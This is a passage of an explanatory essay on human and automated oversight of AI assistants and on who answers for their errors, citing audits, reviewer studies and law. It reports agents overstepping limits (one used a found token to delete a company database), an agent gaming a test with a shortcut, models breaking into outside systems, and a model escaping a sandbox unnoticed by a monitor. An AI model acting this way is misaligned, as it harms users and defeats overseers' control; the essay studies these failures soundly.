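An assistant that manages an inbox can't tell which messages will be audited if the sample is chosen after they are sent. For example, a program that the assistant can't read could pick 20 of the week's sent messages at random on Friday. The assistant may still be careful all week because it knows that audits happen. This doesn't distort the audit, since the care extends to every message, but the result stops being valid if the audits stop. Testing the assistant with requests from a made-up client is much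 riskier, because it may notice that the client is fake.

### Signs that attention is slipping

Planted errors and audits take weeks to show whether oversight still works. In the meantime, the software can record how the principal checks the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues propose several warning signs to look for in these records, though all of them also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent cause |
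|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays constant | The principal is skimming | Messages have become shorter, or the principal knows the clients better |
| Complicated messages take no longer than simple ones | The principal isn't following the details | The principal settled the details earlier, when approving a plan |
| The principal objects less often | The principal has got used to saying yes | The assistant makes fewer errors |
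| The principal stops looking things up when the stakes rise | The principal has stopped reviewing | The assistant now attaches the relevant figures |
| Drafts sound more confident when the principal is tired | The assistant is adapting to weak checking | Routine messages tend to come at the end of the day |

The first sign, a fall in review time with no change in the approval rate, is a little more suspicious than it looks. If review time falls because the assistant has improved, the approval rate should rise too. When it stays the same, either the principal has become faster at finding the same share of errors, or the approval rate was already so close to 100% that it could hardly rise. Planting errors is an easier way to find out which than arguing about it. A principal who spends half as long on each message and still catches 16 out of 20 planted errors has simply become faster.

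Software can also draw the wrong conclusion from these records. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults its user. In a test, one simulated user had approved 19 of 20 decisions, and the agent took this as a preference for fewer check-ins. It stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, although it still asked when a plan touched security-sensitive files. But the same record could come from a careful user whose agent is wrong 5% of the time, or from a user who needs more or better check-ins because they catch only 35% of errors and their agent is wrong about 14% of the time.

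Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance when an employer does it, and that people will adjust to whatever it rewards. An employee whose manager tracks review time can leave a message open without reading it. Someone checking their own inbox has less reason to cheat, but should still keep the records away from the assistant, which might learn from them when nobody is reading.

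### Repairs that don't need an alert principal

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies ranging from reading breaks to redesigned jobs. They sensibly recommend using several together, but they give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from the list which ones are worth a busy person's time.

The safest option is to narrow the assistant's authority, because this works even when the principal isn't paying attention. An assistant that can't send attachments to new addresses can't leak a contract that way, whatever the detection rate. But the principal then has to do the work the assistant no longer can. Writing all 30 delicate messages in the weekly plan would take an hour and a half at three minutes each, while approving them takes half an hour, so most people will want to take back only the most delicate few. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage of MIT proposes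 putting such limits in an "Agent Charter", which specifies whose interests the agent may represent, what it may decide alone and what it must pass on.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of coding agents, moves the approval decision to a point where a command's consequences are visible. Its test system can undo a command that the approver blocks, and it returns the reason to the agent. For comparison, the study includes a design that blocks nothing while the agent works, summarises the changes after each command and leaves the user to judge the final state. Seeing that a command deleted 400 files is much easier than working out from its text that it would. Email doesn't allow this kind of review, because the sender can't see how a recipient reacts and then unsend the message. The nearest equivalent is to hold the message in the outbox for a few hours before it is sent.

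Schrage makes a similar, theoretical proposal called Reflective Escrow, which would hold a proposed decision and the reasons for it until someone has looked at both. His example is a finance chief who tells an agent at midnight to clear the queue, but would have wanted to think about half of it in the morning.

Fewer, larger approvals also save time. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that grouping tasks, with human input at the start and the end, maximises efficiency. Nobody has shown that people miss fewer errors this way. Batches do make some silent errors easier to spot, because the principal can compare the messages. A single quote at last year's price stands out among nine at the current price, but comparing them doesn't help if all ten use last year's price.

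### Making people think first

The other remedies try to raise the detection rate. Cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a decision before they can accept advice on it, are the best supported. In the simplest version, the person records their own answer before seeing the assistant's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first answer one sees, and leaves a record to compare later with the assistant's answer. Another version lets the person choose whether to see the assistant's answer at all.

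Early experiments suggest that these techniques reduce overreliance but that people dislike them, a difficulty Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Renee Gosline has also presented research in which well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency. These experiments involved people taking advice rather than reading their own outgoing mail. Also, a technique that people dislike won't last long in a product they pay for.

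Writing down "decline, ask for a new date" before opening a draft takes perhaps 20 seconds. That adds up to a bearable ten minutes a week if the principal does it only for the 30 delicate messages, but doing it for all 200 would take more than an hour and defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

Answering first would have helped with the invitation the assistant accepted too warmly, since the principal knows whether they want to go. It wouldn't catch last year's price if the principal also remembers that price. One of Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning probes would work better there, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The approval assumes the price hasn't changed, which the principal can check by opening the price list. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants mostly failed because they didn't know where to look, so a question that makes people say where they would check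 should help, though the experiment didn't test one.

A forced pause, such as an approve button that stays grey for ten seconds, is a weaker remedy. It gives people time to think but nothing new to consider, and it adds 33 minutes over 200 messages. Breaks have better evidence behind them, since half an hour's rest fully restored the accuracy of Mackworth's participants. Splitting 200 messages into four 25-minute sittings adds no reading time.

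Rotation needs a second person. Two business partners could read each other's outgoing messages every other week, and each would read them afresh and overlook different things. But they would also see each other's private mail and wouldn't know what the other had promised to whom, so rotation suits a shared customer inbox better than a personal one.

Practice without AI has the weakest evidence behind it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may get worse at working without AI after using it, but the study did not test whether practice would prevent this. Still, writing ten messages a week unaided takes about half an hour, and it would at least keep the principal informed about what their clients are paying. The obvious messages to choose are those the principal has already taken back from the assistant.

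Mitchell and colleagues argue that measures such as breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working as the overseer's judgement declines, because they don't depend on that judgement in the moment. This is true in a company where a manager enforces the measures, but a lone principal has to enforce them on themselves and can skip a break when tired. Mitchell and colleagues also advise that the overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the work, but a lone principal can't follow this advice when approval frees up their own evening.

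### Replacing the person

If human attention is so hard to repair, it may be better to stop relying on it. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, costs little, and caught many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. It deserves serious consideration as an alternative to the principal for much of the work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an automated reviewer checks an agent's actions. Some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For the rest, a fast filter that leans towards blocking gives a yes or no. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to allow an action, and the content of files and web pages, which might contain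 malicious instructions. A separate program scans that content and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The second stage greatly reduces needless interruptions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the reviewer's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

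In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concludes that the system is a big improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reading each request carefully.

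Later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked a newer version of the reviewer with synthetic cases. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the reviewer, and the improvement also held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read during their tasks, which is the most serious kind of attack for an email assistant. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the result mainly shows that the models were already hard to fool. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex probably made more difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review.

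### Flagged sessions and a new default

The evidence closest to ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

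Anthropic's published figures, 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for automated ones, are the shares of flagged sessions that ended in serious harm, so they don't show which mode is more dangerous. Suppose each mode had 63,000 sessions, 63 of which ended in serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 automated ones, perhaps because a blocked action tends to raise a flag, the shares would match Anthropic's figures even though the two modes were equally dangerous. A fair comparison needs the share of all sessions that ended in serious harm, which Anthropic doesn't give.

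The people who chose automated review may also have been more skilled or doing safer work, and because the grader is a model, it may miss the same harms as the reviewer. However, agents run longer without interruptions, so an automated session probably contains more actions that could go wrong, which would make a lower rate of harm per session more impressive. On balance, the comparison is mild evidence for the reviewer, and a controlled experiment also supported it.

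From August 14, 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans with the automated reviewer on, unless the user had chosen otherwise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the reviewer as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In late October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the reviewer has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

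Defaults matter a lot because most people keep them. A principal who keeps the defaults now delegates the checking as well as the work, whereas a year earlier they would have been nominally in charge of every action.

### Who checks the reviewer

Anthropic's experience is a good example of why oversight should be tested. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident.

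Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents tested the search much as planted errors would. The result is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them shows little about how well the search finds other kinds of incidents.

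A principal can test a reviewer by planting errors in what it reads and auditing a random sample of what it lets through. A year of the principal's corrections, about 400 messages, makes a good first test. A reviewer that would have blocked only 100 of them can't replace this principal. This test covers only errors the principal noticed, so it also needs some that give no obvious sign.

Agents are also getting better at evading their reviewers. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor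 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

For an email assistant, the more common difficulty is that a reviewer lacks information about what the principal wants. It can recognise a leaked password without that information, because the leak would be bad for anyone, but it needs Ruth's preferences to judge whether her sister may know about her job offer.

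Two tests from late 2026 suggest that permission questions are hard even when the rules are written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gave reviewers sets of cases in which the same operation was sometimes allowed and sometimes not, for example because a patient had allowed their data to be used for care but not for research. A reviewer passed a scenario only if it judged every case in the set correctly. The best of four reviewer designs passed 34 of 40 scenarios, and the worst passed none. The scenarios were invented, so these results aren't failure rates for real use, but they show that a reviewer's performance depends heavily on its design.

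*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the checkers in three commercial coding agents. Claude Code's was wrong about 32 of the 76 actions it judged. This is far worse than Anthropic's own figures, probably because the test had many more borderline actions than ordinary use does. A principal can apply the remedy in the title by writing down what the assistant may and may not do and giving the list to the reviewer.

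Written limits won't help with everything. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see the files the agent reads, so Anthropic accepts that it can't always tell whether the agent looked something up or made it up. A similar reviewer checking emails couldn't tell whether a quote of $400 matched the price list or should have been $450. It would need access to the price list, which would bring back some of the risk Anthropic was trying to avoid.

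It makes sense for the reviewer to enforce limits and check facts on every message, and for the principal to read only delicate messages and the random sample. Having the principal read everything the reviewer passes would probably add little, since Anthropic's testers rarely caught what the reviewer missed.

### When to take back control

Reading everything again is the natural response to a bad audit, but it helps only if the reader can see the errors. The rule therefore needs both numbers. For each kind of message, the principal decides in advance on t, the largest share of delivered errors they will accept. With full checking, the delivered error rate is p(1 − d), so there are three cases:

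- If p is no more than t, keep sampling.
- If p is above t but p(1 − d) is not, read every message of that kind before it goes out.
- If p(1 − d) is above t, withdraw the assistant's authority over that kind of message, because even full checking would let too many errors through.

Full checking is enough when d, the share of errors the principal catches, is at least 1 − t/p. If the principal accepts a 1% error rate after checking (t) and the AI's error rate is 5% (p), they need to catch 80% of errors. If the AI's error rate is 2%, they need to catch half.

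The principal who caught seven of 20 planted errors and found no errors in 600 messages might accept an error rate of 1% in delivered messages. With a detection rate of 35%, the assistant's error rate could be as high as 1.4%, and checking every message would bring the delivered rate down to 0.9%, so the principal should read them all. If the detection rate is really 15%, the assistant's error rate could be above 3%. Full checking would still leave errors in nearly 3% of delivered messages, so the assistant should stop sending them. For meeting times, the principal can rely on the best estimates and relax the checks. For contracts and diagnoses, they should assume the worse case until tests with more planted errors rule it out.

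After even one serious silent error, the principal should immediately suspend the assistant's authority over that kind of message until they know the cause, even if its average results are good. The same mistake may be in 50 other messages. Old test results also stop being valid after a major update or a new job, since they describe a different assistant.

The AI system should regain authority over one kind of message at a time, after a clean audit and a new test with planted errors. Catching 17 out of 20 errors would put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate at about 62%. If a reviewer has taken over the checking, that reviewer has to pass the same test.

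## Who answers for what the system did

Even if a principal plants test errors, audits the sent folder and takes back authority over contracts, some real mistakes will still go out in their name. The recipients will want somebody to answer for these mistakes. Answering for a mistake can mean accepting blame, paying compensation or putting things right, and much of the argument about AI agents comes from confusing these.

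Suppose Ruth's assistant promises a neighbour that she will look after his dog in a week when she is away. Ruth is to blame if she did something wrong that justifies his anger. She is legally liable if a court would make her pay for the kennel. She has a duty to explain and repair if she is the one who should tell him what happened, help him find a kennel and make sure the assistant doesn't do it again.

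A person can have one of these responsibilities without the others. A father whose toddler breaks a vase in a shop has probably done nothing wrong, but he should still apologise and offer to pay. A man who lets an assistant write his condolence letters may deserve some blame, but nobody can sue him for it.

### An argument for excusing the principal

The earlier evidence about checking suggests an argument that principals will find attractive:

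1. A person is to blame for an error only if they had a fair chance to prevent it.
2. When a stand-in makes the error, effective checking is that chance.
3. Effective checking fades as the system improves.
4. So the principal is not to blame for later errors, even though those errors still carry the principal's name.

Each premise has some support. We don't blame a driver whose new brakes fail without warning. Ruth didn't write the message to her neighbour, so it seems she could have stopped it only by reading it. People check less as a system improves, and when they do check, they often approve things without much attention.

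The philosopher Andreas Matthias reached a similar conclusion in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then causes harm, nobody can fairly be held responsible, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

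The gap in the argument about principals has a different cause. Ruth may be able to predict her assistant's error rate very well, but she loses her chance to prevent the errors because she has become worse at looking for them or has stopped looking.

### Paying without being to blame

The natural objection to the first premise is that courts often make people pay for harm they had no chance to prevent. If a delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, however carefully it hired and trained the driver. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer".

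This objection does not refute the premise, which is about blame, because an employer who has to pay may have done nothing wrong. But it does mean that the principal can't use the argument to avoid paying. Employers have to pay because they profit from the work, can take precautions or buy insurance, and would otherwise leave an injured stranger to bear the cost. These reasons all apply to some extent to a principal who saves hours a week by using an assistant, when some of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people.

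The employers' rule is hard to apply to AI agents. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the rule covers only what employees do within the scope of their employment. Courts decide this partly by asking whether the employee was acting for personal reasons, and an AI system doesn't have personal reasons in the usual sense. The threat of liability also can't make the system more careful, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

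Cheong and colleagues would keep the rule's underlying idea that whoever can best manage a risk should pay when it goes wrong. They suggest liability without fault for certain kinds of harm, and requiring a company that holds the relevant evidence to prove it wasn't responsible. They don't specify which harms, which matters a lot for email because the vendor is better placed to stop an assistant from inventing prices, but the principal is better placed to decide whether it should agree prices at all.

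Blameless people also owe something besides money. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders would try to comfort the driver, but they would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. Few emails do such serious harm, but Ruth would treat her neighbour badly if she told him that her detection rate had fallen and left him to find a kennel.

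### Choices the principal made earlier

The second premise is weaker. Reading a message is the last chance to stop it, but the principal had earlier chances. Ruth decided to use an assistant and what it could send without asking, and perhaps decided to stop reading her Friday sample. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he could have stayed sober or taken a taxi. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier moment when the person was in control.

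Tracing works only if the person could have seen the danger at that earlier moment. If about a hundred of the assistant's errors get through each year, Ruth could have expected some of them to be promises she can't keep. A defender of the principal could use Matthias's point to reply that she could hardly have guessed that her assistant would offer to look after a dog, but she didn't need to foresee that particular error, just as a drunk driver doesn't need to know whom he will hit.

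Tracing also removes an odd result that arises if a court asks only whether reading a harmful message would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If a principal who catches 80% of harmful messages leaves one unread, reading it would probably have prevented the harm. If the principal catches only 35%, the message would probably have gone out anyway. Under that test, a principal who is worse at catching harmful messages has a stronger defence for not reading them.

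This defence fails when we consider the principal's earlier choices. A principal who catches only a third of errors could have learned this by testing themselves on 20 planted errors, and could then have barred the assistant from making promises. That would have prevented the harm however badly they checked its work. They are at fault for letting the assistant handle something they couldn't supervise, without ever testing whether they could.

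### Whether checking has to fade

Principals tend to check less carefully over time, but they can test how well they check and correct any decline. Someone who knows that their attention is slipping and does nothing has a poor excuse. Even at a detection rate of 35%, a principal would still stop about one error in three, and it may be fair to expect them to keep checking when a message could do serious harm.

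The best reply is that many principals lack the means to repair their oversight. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh argue that an overseer needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and time to step in. They found that companies tend to supply buttons for stepping in but neglect the knowledge and the view people need to decide when to press them.

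Part of the evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The scientists found the shortcut only when they read through the agent's steps.

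An ordinary user would struggle to do the same. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. A user would be better off looking up the answer than reading the log to verify it.

People who are officially in charge of a system they can't realistically oversee are convenient to blame when it fails. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame, which protects the machine and the companies behind it. One of Elish's cases was the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying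 by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public blame fell more on the pilots than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

Matthias feared that nobody would answer for the machine, while Elish feared that the wrong person would. A vendor can create either problem. If everyone accepts the argument for excusing principals and doesn't ask who else is responsible, the people the assistant harms have nobody to turn to. If the vendor adds an approve button that nobody can use well, the principal takes the blame for the vendor's design.

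Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because an official is supposedly watching. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its oversight works before it uses the algorithm. A similar rule would make sense for vendors. A company that tells users to review their assistant's messages should have to measure how many errors users catch on its approval screen. The case for such proof is strongest for governments, since citizens can't opt out of their decisions, but it also applies to assistants, because they affect people who never opted in, such as Ruth's neighbour.

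Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for oversight. This works for a laboratory, which can give its staff time, training and the power to stop an agent. Ruth has no employer to give her this support with her inbox, so she and the vendor are left responsible.

The argument therefore excuses Ruth from less blame than it seems to. She isn't to blame for errors that happen despite sensible precautions, or for errors that only the vendor could have made visible. But she is to blame for the kinds of errors she could have expected, if she used the assistant without any tests or limits to guard against them. Which precautions are sensible depends on the stakes, especially for people who don't benefit from the assistant.

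### Whose act an electronic agent's act is

American contract law had a rule for this long before AI assistants existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for business done electronically. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it, and an email assistant fits that definition quite well.

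Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which under the official comments includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The drafters gave the example of a computer that orders more stock when supplies run low. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms, so a principal can't escape a contract merely by proving that they never read it.

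The act still leaves some questions open. It covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between people who have agreed to deal electronically, so it doesn't apply to private promises, such as one to look after a dog. It determines whose act a message was, but leaves the legal consequences to other law. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to take this into account when it happened.

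Section 10 contains a rule that protects individuals who make errors when dealing with someone else's automated system. If a customer orders 1,000 widgets instead of 100 from a company's system, and the system gave no chance to correct the mistake, the customer can cancel. They must report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. When the principal's own system makes the error, the principal usually has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is much less generous.

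Contract law sometimes lets a person out of a contract if the other side had reason to know there had been a mistake. If Ruth's assistant offers a $9,000 piano for $9, the buyer can't expect to keep it. But a poor price usually isn't a mistake in the legal sense, because each side takes the risk of a bad bargain.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36. Air Canada then refused the claim because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

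Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The same reasoning would help someone who receives a message from a stand-in, since they have even less reason to suspect a mistake.

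But the decision doesn't make companies liable for every error. Moffatt won because Rivers found that Air Canada had been negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline gave Rivers almost no evidence about how it ran the chatbot, and a company that could produce good audits might have done better. The case was also a small claim that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's public website rather than one person's assistant.

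### Removing an excuse

A California statute in force since January 1, 2026 rules out one version of Air Canada's argument. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The law applies to principals as well as vendors, because it covers people who used the system. But it doesn't make either of them automatically liable. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, California already required people to take ordinary care. The person suing still has to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

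This is close to the right answer to the argument for excusing principals. Ruth can't defend herself by telling the court that the assistant did it. She can still try to prove that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the error, which is the part of the argument that deserves consideration.

### The FTC chairman and "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a harder line at an event in Austin on September 25, 2026. He promised to resist talk of agents that "break loose" and have wills of their own, according to Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). Ferguson compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies the message to businesses that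 use agents as well as those that build them.

Ferguson also claimed that in many incidents where companies said an agent had escaped their control, the audit trails showed that someone had told it to do what it did. That may be true of some incidents, but not all. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and its backups. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and nobody had told it to delete anything.

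The comparison to a hammer breaks down here because a hammer doesn't look for other tools, but Ferguson's conclusion can hold without it. People left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and people designed a cloud service that deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Several of them could have prevented the loss without predicting exactly what the agent would do. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how to divide responsibility among them.

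Ferguson's remarks aren't law, as Brinsa notes, and his record suggests he wouldn't hold vendors responsible for everything. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable just because others could misuse its product. The FTC dropped the order against Rytr in December 2025.

However, by early October 2026 the agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push businesses to log who authorised each task, which permissions they gave and what limits applied. Zweifel-Keegan also describes how laws that require intent fit agents badly. The main US hacking statute, for example, applies to people who access a computer intentionally, so if an agent breaks into a system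 that nobody told it to enter, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. Contract and consumer law mostly avoid this problem because they seldom require proof that anyone meant to do harm.

### Europe's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

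Article 14 puts a duty on the provider, which avoids part of the problem that Elish, Passi and Singh all describe. Green's objection still partly applies, because the person in charge may miss most errors even if the provider builds every required control.

These duties were originally to apply from August 2, 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

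The dates don't matter for most stand-ins, because an assistant that answers personal email isn't a high-risk system. The same assistant could become one if an employer used it to sort job applicants. The act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on organisations that use AI. Article 14 governs how providers design their systems and doesn't settle who pays after a bad email. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose only loss was a bad deal.

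### What payment records prove

Most of these rules depend on evidence of what the principal asked for and what the agent did. Companies are building the most detailed records for agents that make purchases, because customers dispute charges.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's records show a charge, and the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy. All three are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

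This happens because of how people give agents access to their accounts. When the user connected the agent to the shop, perhaps weeks earlier, the agent received a token, which is data the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token still works when the user tells the agent "don't buy", and the shop never sees that instruction.

According to Fortune, a better system would need five things:

- a link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task
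- limits that apply only to that task
- a way to connect the records of all the companies involved
- a check against the limits before each action
- records that reveal whether anyone has altered them later

If a user asked an agent to look for a shirt, the agent company would turn the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", ask the user to approve them, and digitally sign the approved limits. If the agent then tried to buy the shirt, the shop could refuse the order because the limits rule out a purchase.

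Such records could prove who authorised the agent, what limits applied and which company ignored them, which would settle the dispute over the shirt. But suppose the agent company translates the request as "buy a shirt for up to $30", and the user approves this without reading it. The signed record would prove that the user approved the purchase, but not that they read or understood the terms. If agent companies rely on such approvals, better records could make it easier to blame users for the companies' mistranslations.

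The records are also not enough to decide whether $29 was a sensible price for the shirt, or who should pay when the agent kept to its limits and still chose badly. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as "murky", so a disappointed buyer can't count on much help from the law.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under documented and revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also have the US standards agency find or develop ways to verify that a user had authorized an agent. It wouldn't expressly require evidence that tracks a task from one company to the next, which the owner of the unwanted shirt needs. And if an assistant agrees to a price by email, there may be no payment record until it's too late.

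### A piano sold too cheaply

Suppose Ruth and her sister have inherited a piano worth about $9,000. Her sister has left the sale to Ruth and will get half the money. A dealer emails an offer of $6,000, and Ruth's AI assistant accepts it. By the time Ruth notices, the dealer has booked movers and promised the piano to a customer. The sisters have lost $3,000 between them.

The dealer's position is the same however the message came to be sent. He made an ordinary low offer and got an acceptance from Ruth's address, so he can very probably hold her to the sale under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and contract law. If Ruth refuses to hand over the piano, he can claim the difference between its value and the agreed price, which is also $3,000. She can ask him to release her, but she should be honest about the reason and offer to pay for the movers.

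Ruth was acting as her sister's agent, and human agents owe the people they represent reasonable care. Her sister can therefore claim her $1,500 from Ruth if Ruth was careless, but probably not otherwise.

| How the message went out | Who is mainly to blame | Who should make up the sister's $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth read it and approved it | Ruth | Ruth |
| Ruth approved it unread, as the hundredth prompt of the day | Ruth and the vendor | Ruth, with a contribution from the vendor |
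| The vendor's default setting sent it without approval | The vendor | The vendor |
| It got past a sound audit plan | Nobody | Ruth, unless her sister had agreed to the risk |

If Ruth read the message and approved it, she is as much at fault as if she had written it herself. She could have spent ten minutes looking up the price of similar pianos. She owes her sister an explanation and the money, and a court would probably agree. If the assistant told her, falsely, that similar pianos were selling for $6,000, the vendor would share the blame for the invented price, though Ruth should still have checked it before such a large sale.

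If Ruth approved the message without reading it, after 99 other prompts that day, the law will probably treat her as if she had read it, because she clicked the button and the records prove it. The vendor shares the moral responsibility. A product that asks for approval 100 times a day, and presents a $6,000 sale the same way as a dentist's appointment, practically trains people to click without reading. Anthropic's testers were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session.

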